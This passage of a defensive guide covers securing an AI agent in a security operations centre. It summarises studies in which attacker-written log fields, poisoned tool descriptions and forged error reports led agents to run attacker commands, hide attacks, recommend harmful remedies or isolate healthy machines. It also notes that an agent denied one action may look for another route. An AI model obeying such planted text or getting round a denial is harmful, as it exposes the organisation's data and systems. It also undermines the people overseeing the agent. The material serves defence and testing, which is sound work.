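Even when tools have distinct names, agents tend to choose those with persuasive descriptions, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. They recommend a standard format for descriptions. For example, the company's host could replace "the best and fastest way to check any domain" with "looks up one domain in the threat feed".

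### Tools that change after approval

An engineer's review of a connector does not cover later changes to it. In a 2025 demonstration, Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. It had no access to WhatsApp, but the new description led the agent to take messages from the trusted server and expose them without the user's approval. A small, seemingly harmless connector could expose data from a SIEM connector on the same host in the same way.

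It is unclear how often attackers do this. Kraishan's scan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories and would miss disguised wording or a description that changed later. Padilla's automated tests flagged 47 of 414 live servers for tool poisoning, a category that includes unannounced changes, but Padilla did not measure how many of these flags were false.

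Kraishan compared the published versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address, and that 40.6% had done so "silently", keeping the same identifiers. Most of these silent changes were rewritten descriptions, and many were probably harmless. But 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan does not suggest that these moves were malicious, but neither the registry nor a client can tell a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it would have no record of a switch like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

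The company should save each server's address along with the approved tool definitions, so that a change to either blocks the connector. When a vendor publishes an update, the engineer compares the new definitions with the saved ones, repeats the tests for logins and outgoing traffic, and tries one action that the connector should reject.

### Why settings drift

Settings also change between updates, usually for reasons that seem sensible at the time. For example, when a SIEM search fails at 02:00, an engineer might open the firewall to every address, intending to close it in the morning. Sometimes a setting stays the same but becomes outdated because the company changes. If an office moves to a new range of internal addresses, a rule that protected its laptops may now cover the printers.

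After the July incidents, Anthropic reviewed its internal tests and found more configuration faults. Models had used some of them but had not compromised anything outside the test environments.

An analyst who installs a connector on a laptop without approval bypasses change control, the process by which a company reviews and records changes before they go live. The NSA recommends regular network scans for servers that are unapproved, outdated, accessible without a login or connected to the internet without restriction. Servers can change the network ports they use, so the agency suggests comparing successive scans. Network scans miss local servers started through stdio because these open no port. To find them, the SOC can use its EDR to search employees' computers for MCP settings files.

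Testing every configuration quickly becomes impossible as connectors are added. Suppose each of the six connectors has three on/off settings: whether it requires a login, whether it can reach the internet, and whether it can change data. The 18 settings have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A seventh connector multiplies that by eight, to 2,097,152. In general, n connectors with k on/off settings each have 2ᵏⁿ combinations.

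Many faults depend on only one or two settings, which makes testing more manageable. Eight well-chosen configurations can cover every combination of values for every pair of the 18 settings. But the Now Assist attack needed a combination of three settings, and a test that covers only pairs can miss such combinations.

It is easier to approve one configuration, test it thoroughly and look for departures from it. A program can compare the live settings with a record of the approved ones every night, which takes 18 comparisons for six connectors and 21 for seven. The agent's account must not be able to edit the record, and a second engineer should approve any permanent change. Temporary changes, like the firewall rule opened at 02:00, should have an expiry time so that no engineer has to remember to reverse them.

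## Handling logs, alerts and messages that attackers can write

Even a correctly configured SIEM connector delivers text that outsiders wrote. The company has to keep that text as evidence, so it needs to limit the effect the text can have once the agent reads it.

### How a login name reaches the agent

Suppose an outsider tries to log in to one of the company's servers and types a sentence where the username belongs.

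1. The server finds no such account and refuses the login.
2. The server records the time, the address of the connecting computer and the attempted username. It keeps the username because repeated failures against real names are a sign of password guessing.
3. The SIEM copies each value into a named field. Analysts can search for the sentence or count it, but the SIEM never acts on it.
4. Repeated failures trigger an alert, and the agent searches the SIEM for the records behind it.
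5. The connector returns the records as text, and the host adds them to the model's input alongside the company's instructions.

The sentence can become an instruction at step 5. The SIEM treats it as a username because it is in the username field. In the model's input, the field name is just more text, and the model may give it less weight than the sentence that follows.

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* shows that attackers can mislead a model through text they put in logs, using a browser name, a username for a remote login and a failed Windows login. Three different models summarised the logs, and each reported a false source address that the tester had chosen. In the Windows case, the summary also named a payroll computer that had nothing to do with the login, so an agent that trusted it might have isolated the wrong computer. The Windows log kept 120 characters in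 the username field and another 120 in the domain field, although the tester had expected usernames to be limited to 20. These were single demonstrations, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

*Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster from Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 security conference, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM and tested which could steer the agents that read them. The possible effects include suppressed alerts, decoy investigations and tool calls chosen by the attacker.

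For their USENIX Security 2026 paper, *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues sent automated requests to three test applications: an online shop, a hotel-booking service and a social network. Every 100 requests left about 6 entries containing the researchers' text in the shop's records, 22 in the booking service's and 75 in the social network's. An attacker can also influence when the agent reads the text. In these tests, 100 web errors within a minute raised an alert and started the agent.

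The company can use a harmless marker to trace how text from outsiders reaches its agent. An engineer types a unique made-up word into every field an outsider can fill in, including login names, browser names and email subjects, and then searches for that word in the text the agent receives.

### Five kinds of hostile text

| Class | What the text does |
|---|---|
| Direct command | Tells the model to ignore its instructions |
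| False authority | Claims to come from an administrator or SOC manager |
| False structure | Imitates the end of the log and the start of a trusted message |
| Disguised command | Makes a command look like encoded or system-generated data |
| Misleading evidence | Offers a false but plausible explanation or remedy |

Attackers have already tried the first class on AI analysts. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima cites a malware sample that contained a request to report that no malware was present. The security company Check Point found the sample.

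*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested the first four classes on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In three separate tasks, the model had to label logs as harmless, suspicious or malicious, summarise them, and recommend a response. The study covered all 48 combinations of the four classes, the three tasks and four levels of defence. Each combination used 200 synthetic logs, 120 of which recorded an attack and carried the hostile text in one field.

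The undefended model received the log as plain text. The first defence put labels around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted. Of the other two defences, one added a filter to those labels that removed suspicious phrases, and the other added a step that forced the answer into a fixed form. The table shows how often the two most effective attack classes succeeded.

| Task and class | No defence | Labelled fields | Labels and filter | Labels and fixed output |
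|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling, false structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, false structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice, false structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all tasks and all four classes | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

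Direct commands never made the model label an attack harmless, and they affected at most 15% of summaries. Disguised commands failed every time. The failure of these commands also suggests that the model rarely missed an attack unless hostile text misled it, so the other results mostly reflect the effect of that text.

Summaries were the easiest output to manipulate because a summary can mislead by leaving something out. In the 96% case, the model omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but it never explicitly called an attack harmless. A monitoring program that searched for the word "harmless" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

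Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from the results of earlier research. It predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended model, but in reality they hid none. If a SOC tests its agent only with well-known phrases about ignoring instructions, the agent could therefore get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to a note forged to look like it came from an administrator.

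### How much the model matters

Resistance to hostile text in logs varies widely between models. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as cloud-debugging agents that could read logs and propose commands. Each model received 32 hostile texts five times each, for 160 trials per model, and the test software intercepted the commands so that none ran. Each model also received ten harmless records five times each, some of which described completed repairs.

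| Model | Issued the attacker's exact command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command on harmless records | Issued the attacker's exact command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
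| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the hostile trials and in none of the harmless ones. The hostile text probably influenced it, even though the first column of results shows that it didn't follow the text's instructions exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on hostile ones, so part of its risk didn't come from attackers.

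Recognising an attack was not always enough to stop a model from acting on it either. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious outside address from one command but still issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Telling models only to report their findings helped a lot in most cases, but Llama still issued the attacker's command in 30% of trials. Withholding permission to make changes would have protected all eight.

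All eight models are now old. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports the closest test of a current one, using Gemini 4 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite in a simulated company with 26 types of attack. A language model that triaged alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks, so no analyst would have seen them. It missed these attacks without any attempt to deceive it, and missed more when fields the attacker controlled contained cover stories. A newer model therefore doesn't make it safe to let an agent close alerts unsupervised.

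### Why filters miss plausible lies

Pasquini and colleagues tested the fifth class, misleading evidence, on agents that diagnose faults in IT systems. Their hostile text contained a believable cause for a fault and a remedy that would weaken the system, such as installing an older version with a known flaw. They also triggered errors that matched the false explanation, so the rest of the log seemed to support it.

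The researchers tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful remedies, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent recommended the harmful remedy in about 90% of the 180 trials. GPT-4o did so in 96% of its trials and GPT-4.1, the newer model, in 84%. Both models are old. The researchers also tried replacing the false explanation with ten standard attempts to override the model's instructions. None succeeded on the easiest target, and the agent usually either reported an attack or ignored the text.

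A human approver might not catch the false remedy, because the agents often supported it with real details they had looked up, such as the exact version of the web server. This made the recommendation look better researched than the attacker's original text.

Of three programs designed to detect prompt injection, Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 missed every false explanation, and DataSentinel, a research system, caught 15%. Shah tested filters on 32 texts inside logs that, unlike the false explanations, contained commands. Microsoft's filter and an open-source filter each caught one, and Google's caught none. All three recognised the same texts outside a log, so the surrounding timestamps and error messages hid them.

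These filters look for text that is addressed to the model, includes a claim of authority over it or contains instructions for it. A false explanation may have none of these features. Genuine logs and tickets also describe causes and suggested fixes, so a filter strict enough to block false explanations would block many real ones.

Judging whether an explanation is false also requires facts from outside the text. For example, if a login name refers to planned maintenance, the company's change calendar can show whether any was planned.

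### When hostile text leads to an action

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which sells protection for AI agents, showed in a demonstration called "agentjacking" that text in operational data could make widely used coding agents run an attacker's program. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the demonstration, which used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. Sentry's customers publish a key in their websites' code so that visitors' browsers can submit reports. Anyone can use this key to submit a false report.

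Tenet's false error report contained a command formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP and ran the command with the developer's privileges. This worked 85% of the time across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. These organisations would accept a false report, but some may have no agent that reads it.

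The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the attacker's command even when told to ignore untrusted data. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and declined to change the underlying design. It added a filter for one string, which attackers could get past by rewording the text.

An attacker may want the agent in a SOC to turn the company's defences against the company. Nguyen calls this "actuator hijacking" and demonstrated it on a working detection system whose model could change firewall rules. The attacker had no access to the SOC and could only cause activity on a monitored computer. Without defences against hostile log text, such text led to a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one of them, the system blocked the gateway that connects its network to other networks.

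None of the eight attacks succeeded when every defence was active. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since eight attacks that each had a 30% chance of success would all fail about 6% of the time. The test also covered only one model and one installation.

### Twenty tries

A low attack success rate may not protect the company if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 11.8%, the average success rate under Pandey and Bhujang's strongest defence.

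| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 5 | 47% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 92% |

Real attempts are not independent, and 11.8% is an average over different kinds of attack. Under that defence, false authority succeeded about 26% of the time across the three tasks, false structure 21%, and the other two classes almost never. If attempts within a class were independent, an attacker who picked one class at random and tried it 20 times would have only about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who knew to use false authority would have a chance of more than 99%.

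Repeated attacks with the same text may not be independent, because a model often gives the same answer to the same text. Pandey and Bhujang ran their model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. A 33% success rate may therefore mean that the text works nearly every time on a third of the logs and almost never on the rest. Shah's tests allowed more randomness, but GPT-4o still followed one text in all five trials and another in none.

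Repeating hostile text within one batch of logs can weaken the attack. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models, all now old, that summarised logs selected by a search program. With ten logs, one of them hostile, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs. When the testers repeated the hostile entry, the rate fell to 13.6%, although the text reached the model every time. The testers suggest that the models may have treated the repeated text as noise.

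Attempts also affect one another because analysts and attackers react to them. An analyst who sees twenty strange login names may block the sender. But an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked, for example because a connection suddenly stops, can improve the next one.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on the goal. Making the agent isolate a laptop takes one successful attempt, but hiding an intrusion that raises five alerts requires getting all five closed. If each attempt has a 33% chance of success and the attempts are independent, all five will succeed about 0.4% of the time. If one text fools the model on either all five alerts or none, the chance stays at 33%. This kind of dependence helps an attacker who needs several successes in a row, but hurts one who can try several times and needs only one success.

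### Fixed output fields

A fixed output limits the model to a few permitted answers, such as "harmless", "suspicious" or "malicious", instead of free text. This stops an attacker's sentence from passing through a summary into a ticket or another agent's input, but the model can still pick the wrong answer.

Results differ on how much it helps. Nakajima tested four models in a forensic agent examining a compromised Windows computer, with 50 trials for each of four prompts. The hostile text was hidden in a scheduled task and imitated the end of a tool's reply.

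| Successful attacks by prompt | gpt-oss-120B | qwen3-235B | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

In Pandey and Bhujang's test, fixed output lowered the average rate, but false claims of authority still hid 33% of attacks in the labelling task, more than twice the rate with labelled fields alone. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington's February 2026 workshop paper, reports that forcing a GPT-4 agent's proposals into a fixed format reduced unsafe actions only from 22% to 18% in cases with hostile or misleading logs.

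The difference may be due as much to the instructions as to the format. Nakajima's strict prompt also required the model to work in steps and give reasons and indicators for its verdict, while the casual prompt called for one sentence. Pandey and Bhujang fitted the answer into a template after the model produced it. The six-tool company should therefore ask for the evidence behind each verdict and allow "unclear" as an answer, so the model doesn't have to guess.

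### Filtering and masking

Filters work better on attacks they were built to recognise. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 hostile texts placed in realistic log entries. An unprotected 14-billion-parameter model recognised 25% of them. Adding a guardrail program that used further model calls to check inputs and outputs raised the share recognised to 94.5%, and the program blocked only one of 1,000 ordinary log lines.

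The texts came from published collections of harmful requests, some with added disguises, so the result is weak evidence of how well the checks catch plausible lies. The checks also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single Apple machine, so ten calls in a row would take more than two minutes. Screening the text first with a smaller model cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58%.

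Masking hides every value that an outsider could have written, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Pasquini and colleagues sent a marker word through each application to find those values. Their software then generated patterns to locate the values in later logs and replaced each one with a label such as "username-17". No attack from the earlier experiment succeeded against the masked logs. On 12 ordinary fault-finding tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with masking and 18 without.

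Masking log values with labels hides the attacker's text from the agent, and that text is often what a SOC analyst needs to examine. An agent can't judge a suspicious script from the label "command-line-8". Masking still suits many searches, because each value keeps the same label throughout. The agent can see that "username-17" failed to log in on 40 servers and ask the connector for other records of it without reading the name. Analysts can still open the original log.

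Masking also has to cover every route by which text reaches the agent. A new application version may log a field that no pattern matches, and a malicious connector can add text that never came from a log. An engineer should repeat the marker test after each change to the applications or the SIEM.

### Separating the reader from the actor

When the text itself matters, the company can give it to a separate model that has no tools and returns only a few fixed values. The agent that can request actions sees only those values, so the attacker's text never reaches it. An attacker may still trick the model into returning a false value.

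The company can limit the harm by restricting what the agent may do with each value. If the reader returns "malicious", the agent may start an investigation but may not isolate anything on that result alone, because an attacker could be trying to make a harmless computer look compromised. If the reader returns "harmless", the alert stays open until evidence from another source supports closing it.

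The component that carries out an action also needs its own checks. Koutidis and colleagues restrict their model to a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and ordinary code builds the command. This stops an attacker from inserting their own command. But a format check would not have prevented the outage in Nguyen's demonstration, because the address of the company's gateway is correctly formatted.

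Nguyen and Addington therefore check where the information came from. Nguyen requires the target of an action to come from a trusted field in the parsed log, never from the model's free text. Addington's system, Agent-Lock, gives each source a trust score and refuses major actions based on sources with low scores. Hostile texts succeeded in eight of ten cases without this check and in none with it. Eight of ten is hard to reconcile with the 18% above, which covered the same ten cases and five others, so the finding that the check helps is more reliable than the measured size of the improvement.

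In Agent-Lock's sample policy, the check looks up the source that the model named in its proposal, so a misled model could name a trusted one. The company's playbook should fetch the cited record itself. It should also assign trust to individual fields instead of whole products, since an EDR record can combine a reliable device ID with a command line that the attacker typed.

Fixed rules can also decide which alerts the model may close. In Canale's full design, alerts above a set risk score go straight to analysts. About 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts this way over three simulated periods. The model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, and an attacker who adapted the cover stories failed in all seven attempts. In three new simulations, the model wrongly closed four attacks, so the rules reduced its mistakes but did not eliminate them. The whole system found only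 57% to 61% of all attacks, and only 17% of attacks of types it had not been tuned for.

### Checking against the raw logs

Some false statements are easy to catch because the original record contradicts them. In LevelBlue's demonstrations, the log still held the true source address. A short program could have compared it with the address in the summary and rejected the mismatch. Better still, the program can copy addresses, times and device names directly into the report so the model never has to repeat them.

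Omissions are harder to catch, but a program can list the detection rules that fired and flag any missing from the summary. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields behind any verdict of "harmless". An analyst can then see whether the verdict depends on a server's own measurement or on text supplied by an outsider.

Code can also answer questions about the whole log, so the model doesn't have to estimate from a few lines. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes a system in which a model sees some sample lines and writes a program that reads every line. Hostile text in the sample could still influence the program, so the paper suggests having people review programs for critical logs and comparing the results of several attempts. Agreement between attempts is only modest reassurance if the same hostile line misled them all. The program runs without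 network access, so it cannot send the log to an outsider.

Each field in a raw log is only as reliable as its source. In the record of a failed Windows login, the workstation name comes from the connecting computer, so even the raw log can contain a false name. A match between the model's summary and the log shows only that the model copied the name correctly. To find out which computer connected, the agent needs a source the attacker did not write, such as the company's record of which device held the IP address at that time.

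The company should test these defences together before the agent handles live alerts, and again whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Each test should use all five classes of text, in both small and large batches of logs, and should be repeated without the hostile text for comparison. The engineer also has to confirm that the hostile text reached the model. In one of the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, with 100 logs and one hostile entry, the attack never succeeded, but the search program had never selected that entry, so the success rate of zero was not evidence that the model could resist the attack.

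## Checking that existing controls still work, and disconnecting the agent

The company also has to test the rules and monitoring it had before it connected the agent. Most of these controls were designed for people, who keep office hours, work at a limited speed and can answer questions afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that governance mechanisms designed for humans do not always work for AI agents. A control that fails for this reason still runs and leaves a record, so checking that it is switched on does not show whether it works.

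### Five controls that assume a person

#### Separation of duties

The company's rule that a second analyst must approve every account closure is meant to ensure that two people each look at the evidence. If an agent both proposes the closure and writes the case summary, the process can still comply with the rule, but the approver reads only the agent's version of events. If the company adds a checking agent that runs on the same model, one misleading log entry may mislead both agents, even though they have separate accounts.

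An engineer can test whether the approver checks the evidence by using a dummy account and a summary that contradicts the identity system, such as one reporting a sign-in from abroad that never happened. If the approver agrees without opening the sign-in record, the approval no longer provides an independent check. The engineer should also try to approve a closure from the agent's own account, which the SOAR should block.

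#### Change approval

Change approval depends on somebody planning a change, describing it and waiting for a decision. An agent works in small steps, and a reviewer who sees only the last one may miss their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then ask to send it. The tool, recipient and filename are all acceptable, so nothing in the request shows the problem.

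Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, raises the question of what "deny" means if an agent can find another way. An agent that is not allowed to disable an account might propose resetting the password and ending every session, which also locks the owner out. To test for this, the engineer refuses a proposal in a practice case and watches what the agent tries next. The engineer then approves isolating a device, changes the device ID before the command runs, and confirms that the SOAR rejects the altered command.

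#### Alert review

SOCs often re-examine a sample of closed alerts. This works if whoever closed an alert had read the evidence and mistakes are scattered across analysts and alert types. An agent can repeat one mistake on every similar alert, and an analyst who files its draft makes the mistake look like a human judgement. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues found that analysts sent the agent a follow-up message on only 17 of 108 tickets. On 26 tickets, they deleted the uncertainty the agent had stated. They may have had good reasons, since they knew the network better, but anyone who later reads only the closing report would not see that uncertainty.

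The company can plant 20 simulated attacks among its live alerts, each with a draft that wrongly labels it harmless, and count how many the analysts catch. If they miss all 20, a random 5% sample of closed alerts would include one of them on average. Sampling each type of alert separately is better at catching a repeated mistake.

#### Audit logs

When a log entry names an analyst, an investigator can ask that person to explain the action. If it names an agent, the investigator can ask the model, but its answer is a new guess based on whatever records were saved. The entry may also look normal because the agent had permission to act.

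To test the logs, an engineer runs one practice case through all six tools and gives the records to a colleague who was not involved. Within an hour, the colleague should be able to identify the alert that started the case, the text the model read before it acted, anyone who approved the action, and the laptop's final state.

#### Detection of unusual account behaviour

Software that looks for stolen accounts learns each person's usual hours, locations and amount of activity. An agent works all night and may open hundreds of messages in a busy week. This activity sets off alarms until an engineer exempts the agent's account or the software learns to treat it as normal. After that, a thief with the agent's token may go unnoticed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that detection models tuned to normal behaviour can miss a false agent identity in this way.

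The company can test its alerts by using the agent's credential from a different machine to read 50 messages that belong to no open case. If nobody receives an alert, the company should add fixed rules that flag any login from another machine and any read without an open case number. These rules would be too strict for most employees, but they suit an agent because its work is narrow.

### When approvals outgrow the reviewers

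Suppose the company receives 400 alerts a day, and the agent proposes a change that needs approval for 8% of them. At three minutes each, those 32 approvals take 96 minutes, which an analyst can fit in alongside other tasks. If the share rises to 40%, the 160 approvals take eight hours, a full shift without a break.

A new model version, a more cautious prompt or a noisy detection rule could cause such an increase without anyone deciding on it. High shares are plausible, since the university agent judged 65% of its tickets uncertain or malicious, though analysts had picked those tickets.

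The queue may never look too long, because reviewers can work faster. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, and half of the requests were unsafe. With an ordinary approval prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds. At that speed, 160 approvals take only about 43 minutes.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
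|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing more information clearly helped. Stating the consequence may not have helped further, since the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and every other request they saw was unsafe. Harmful proposals should be much rarer in a SOC, so reviewers there have less reason to stay alert.

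Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a similar rate among people with no professional software background. Participants supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve or reject each action approved 40.3% of these seven. Letting participants write standing rules in advance raised that figure by 20 percentage points. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and usually approved the action when asked.

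Reviewers may also become less careful with repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, while approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Comments per review dropped by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The researchers think habituation is the best explanation, but they cannot rule out that the code improved, which would also reduce comments.

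Some users stop reviewing the agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically.

Trained analysts would probably do better than most of these participants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and no evidence in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the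 general public did. The university SOC's analysts also rejected a third of the agent's verdicts.

Expert reviewers still have limited time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. Rejecting a proposal in a SOC usually takes more effort than approving it, because the analyst must then find another way to handle the alert.

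*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when requests exceed a reviewer's capacity. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of requests reaches that capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50, a single reviewer in the example would catch every harmful proposal among 32, but only about 55% of those spread evenly among 160. Turan assumed this curve and did not measure it in people, so the 55% is only an illustration. In the model, asking for more approvals can make a system less safe. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the system sent only 64% of actions.

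According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argues for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions for approval.

The company could allow each reviewer 40 approvals a shift, or two hours' work. After that, further proposals become ordinary cases for an analyst to investigate, with no approve button. Each request should show the affected account or laptop, the consequence of the proposed action, and records taken directly from the source tools. The company should also plant a few harmful requests every week, and send reviewers fewer requests if they approve more than one in ten of the planted ones.

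### Turning automatic responses against their owner

An attacker can also try to make security tools cause damage themselves. In research presented in 2024, Bar and Cohen of the security company SafeBreach tricked endpoint security products into deleting legitimate files and databases. These products recognise some malware by a short sequence of bytes, so the researchers placed such a sequence in a file that outsiders can write to, such as a web server's log, and the product deleted the whole file. TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases* explains that an attacker could register on a website with the sequence in the username, which the site would save in its database. Microsoft partly acknowledged the findings but decided not to pursue them further.

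That attack involved no AI and needed an exact sequence of bytes. An agent that judges evidence may respond to anything suspicious enough. Suppose an attacker wants the finance department offline on payday and sends 30 employees a harmless script that behaves like the start of a known attack. The EDR raises 30 alerts, and the agent finds the same email and domain behind each one, which makes the case look stronger. It then follows the rules and isolates the laptops one after another, although all of them are healthy.

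Ordinary maintenance can have the same effect. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) describes two scenarios. In one, staff move many files, and an agent mistakes the renaming for ransomware and isolates a server that customers depend on. In the other, clocks drift during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent treats the failed logins as an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation.

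They recommend requiring two independent signs of ransomware before isolating anything, and limiting the agent to recommendations when it lacks current information about planned changes. For the company, 30 alerts caused by one email should therefore count as one sign. A second sign could be firewall traffic that the email cannot explain.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much disruption a defender's own actions can cause. In each two-hour run, an automated attacker operated in a practice network of 37 virtual machines while simulated employees set off false alerts. Defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. The scoring penalized them both for machines the attacker controlled and for machines they had disabled themselves.

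| Defender | Average cost, attacker on a direct route | Average cost, attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Best trained agent | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing against the direct attacker incurred half the penalty of using the best agent. These agents had learned by trial and error in a simulator and were not language models, only five people took part, and the scoring penalized downtime heavily, so the results don't predict how a current SOC agent would perform. They still show why a launch test should compare the agent with doing nothing as well as with analysts.

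The cap of five isolations an hour does not limit the damage enough by itself. Since each isolation lasts four hours, 20 laptops could be offline at once, and the agent could perform 120 isolations a day. The company needs several limits, all enforced by the SOAR. The values below are starting points.

| What the limit covers | Starting value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolations in an hour | 5 | Gives analysts time to notice a mistake |
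| Laptops isolated at once | 10 | Stops isolations from accumulating |
| Isolations based on the same email, domain or detection rule | 2, until an analyst has looked | Stops one piece of false evidence from spreading |
| Laptops isolated in one department | One in ten | Keeps payroll and similar work going |
| Messages quarantined in an hour | 50 | Stops one bad match from emptying mailboxes |
| Account closures waiting for approval | 10 | Protects the second analyst's attention |
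| Isolations of SOC staff's own computers | 0 | Keeps the people who can undo a mistake online |

An attacker could use decoys to exhaust these limits before the real attack. Reaching any limit should therefore page the on-call analyst, who can raise it. The EDR should also keep blocking known malware itself, whether or not the agent has reached a limit.

### A launch in four stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases and evaluating them continuously to decide when to expand or reduce their access, but they do not set thresholds for those decisions. The thresholds below are for the invented company, which should write its thresholds down before the first stage so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results.

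| Stage | What the agent may do | Move on when | Halt if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigate saved copies of past incidents | It identifies at least 95% of the real attacks and cites the right evidence | It follows planted instructions or cites evidence that does not exist |
| Parallel run, at least four weeks | Read live data and record proposals that nobody carries out | It catches all 60 planted attacks, under 5% of its proposals are wrong, and it proposes changes on under 10% of alerts | It calls a planted attack harmless, or proposes changes on over 20% of alerts in a day |
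| Limited powers | Quarantine messages and isolate laptops in one department while analysts are on duty | At most one of 50 actions is wrong, and analysts can undo each within 15 minutes | An action has no complete record, two are wrong in a week, or an undo fails |
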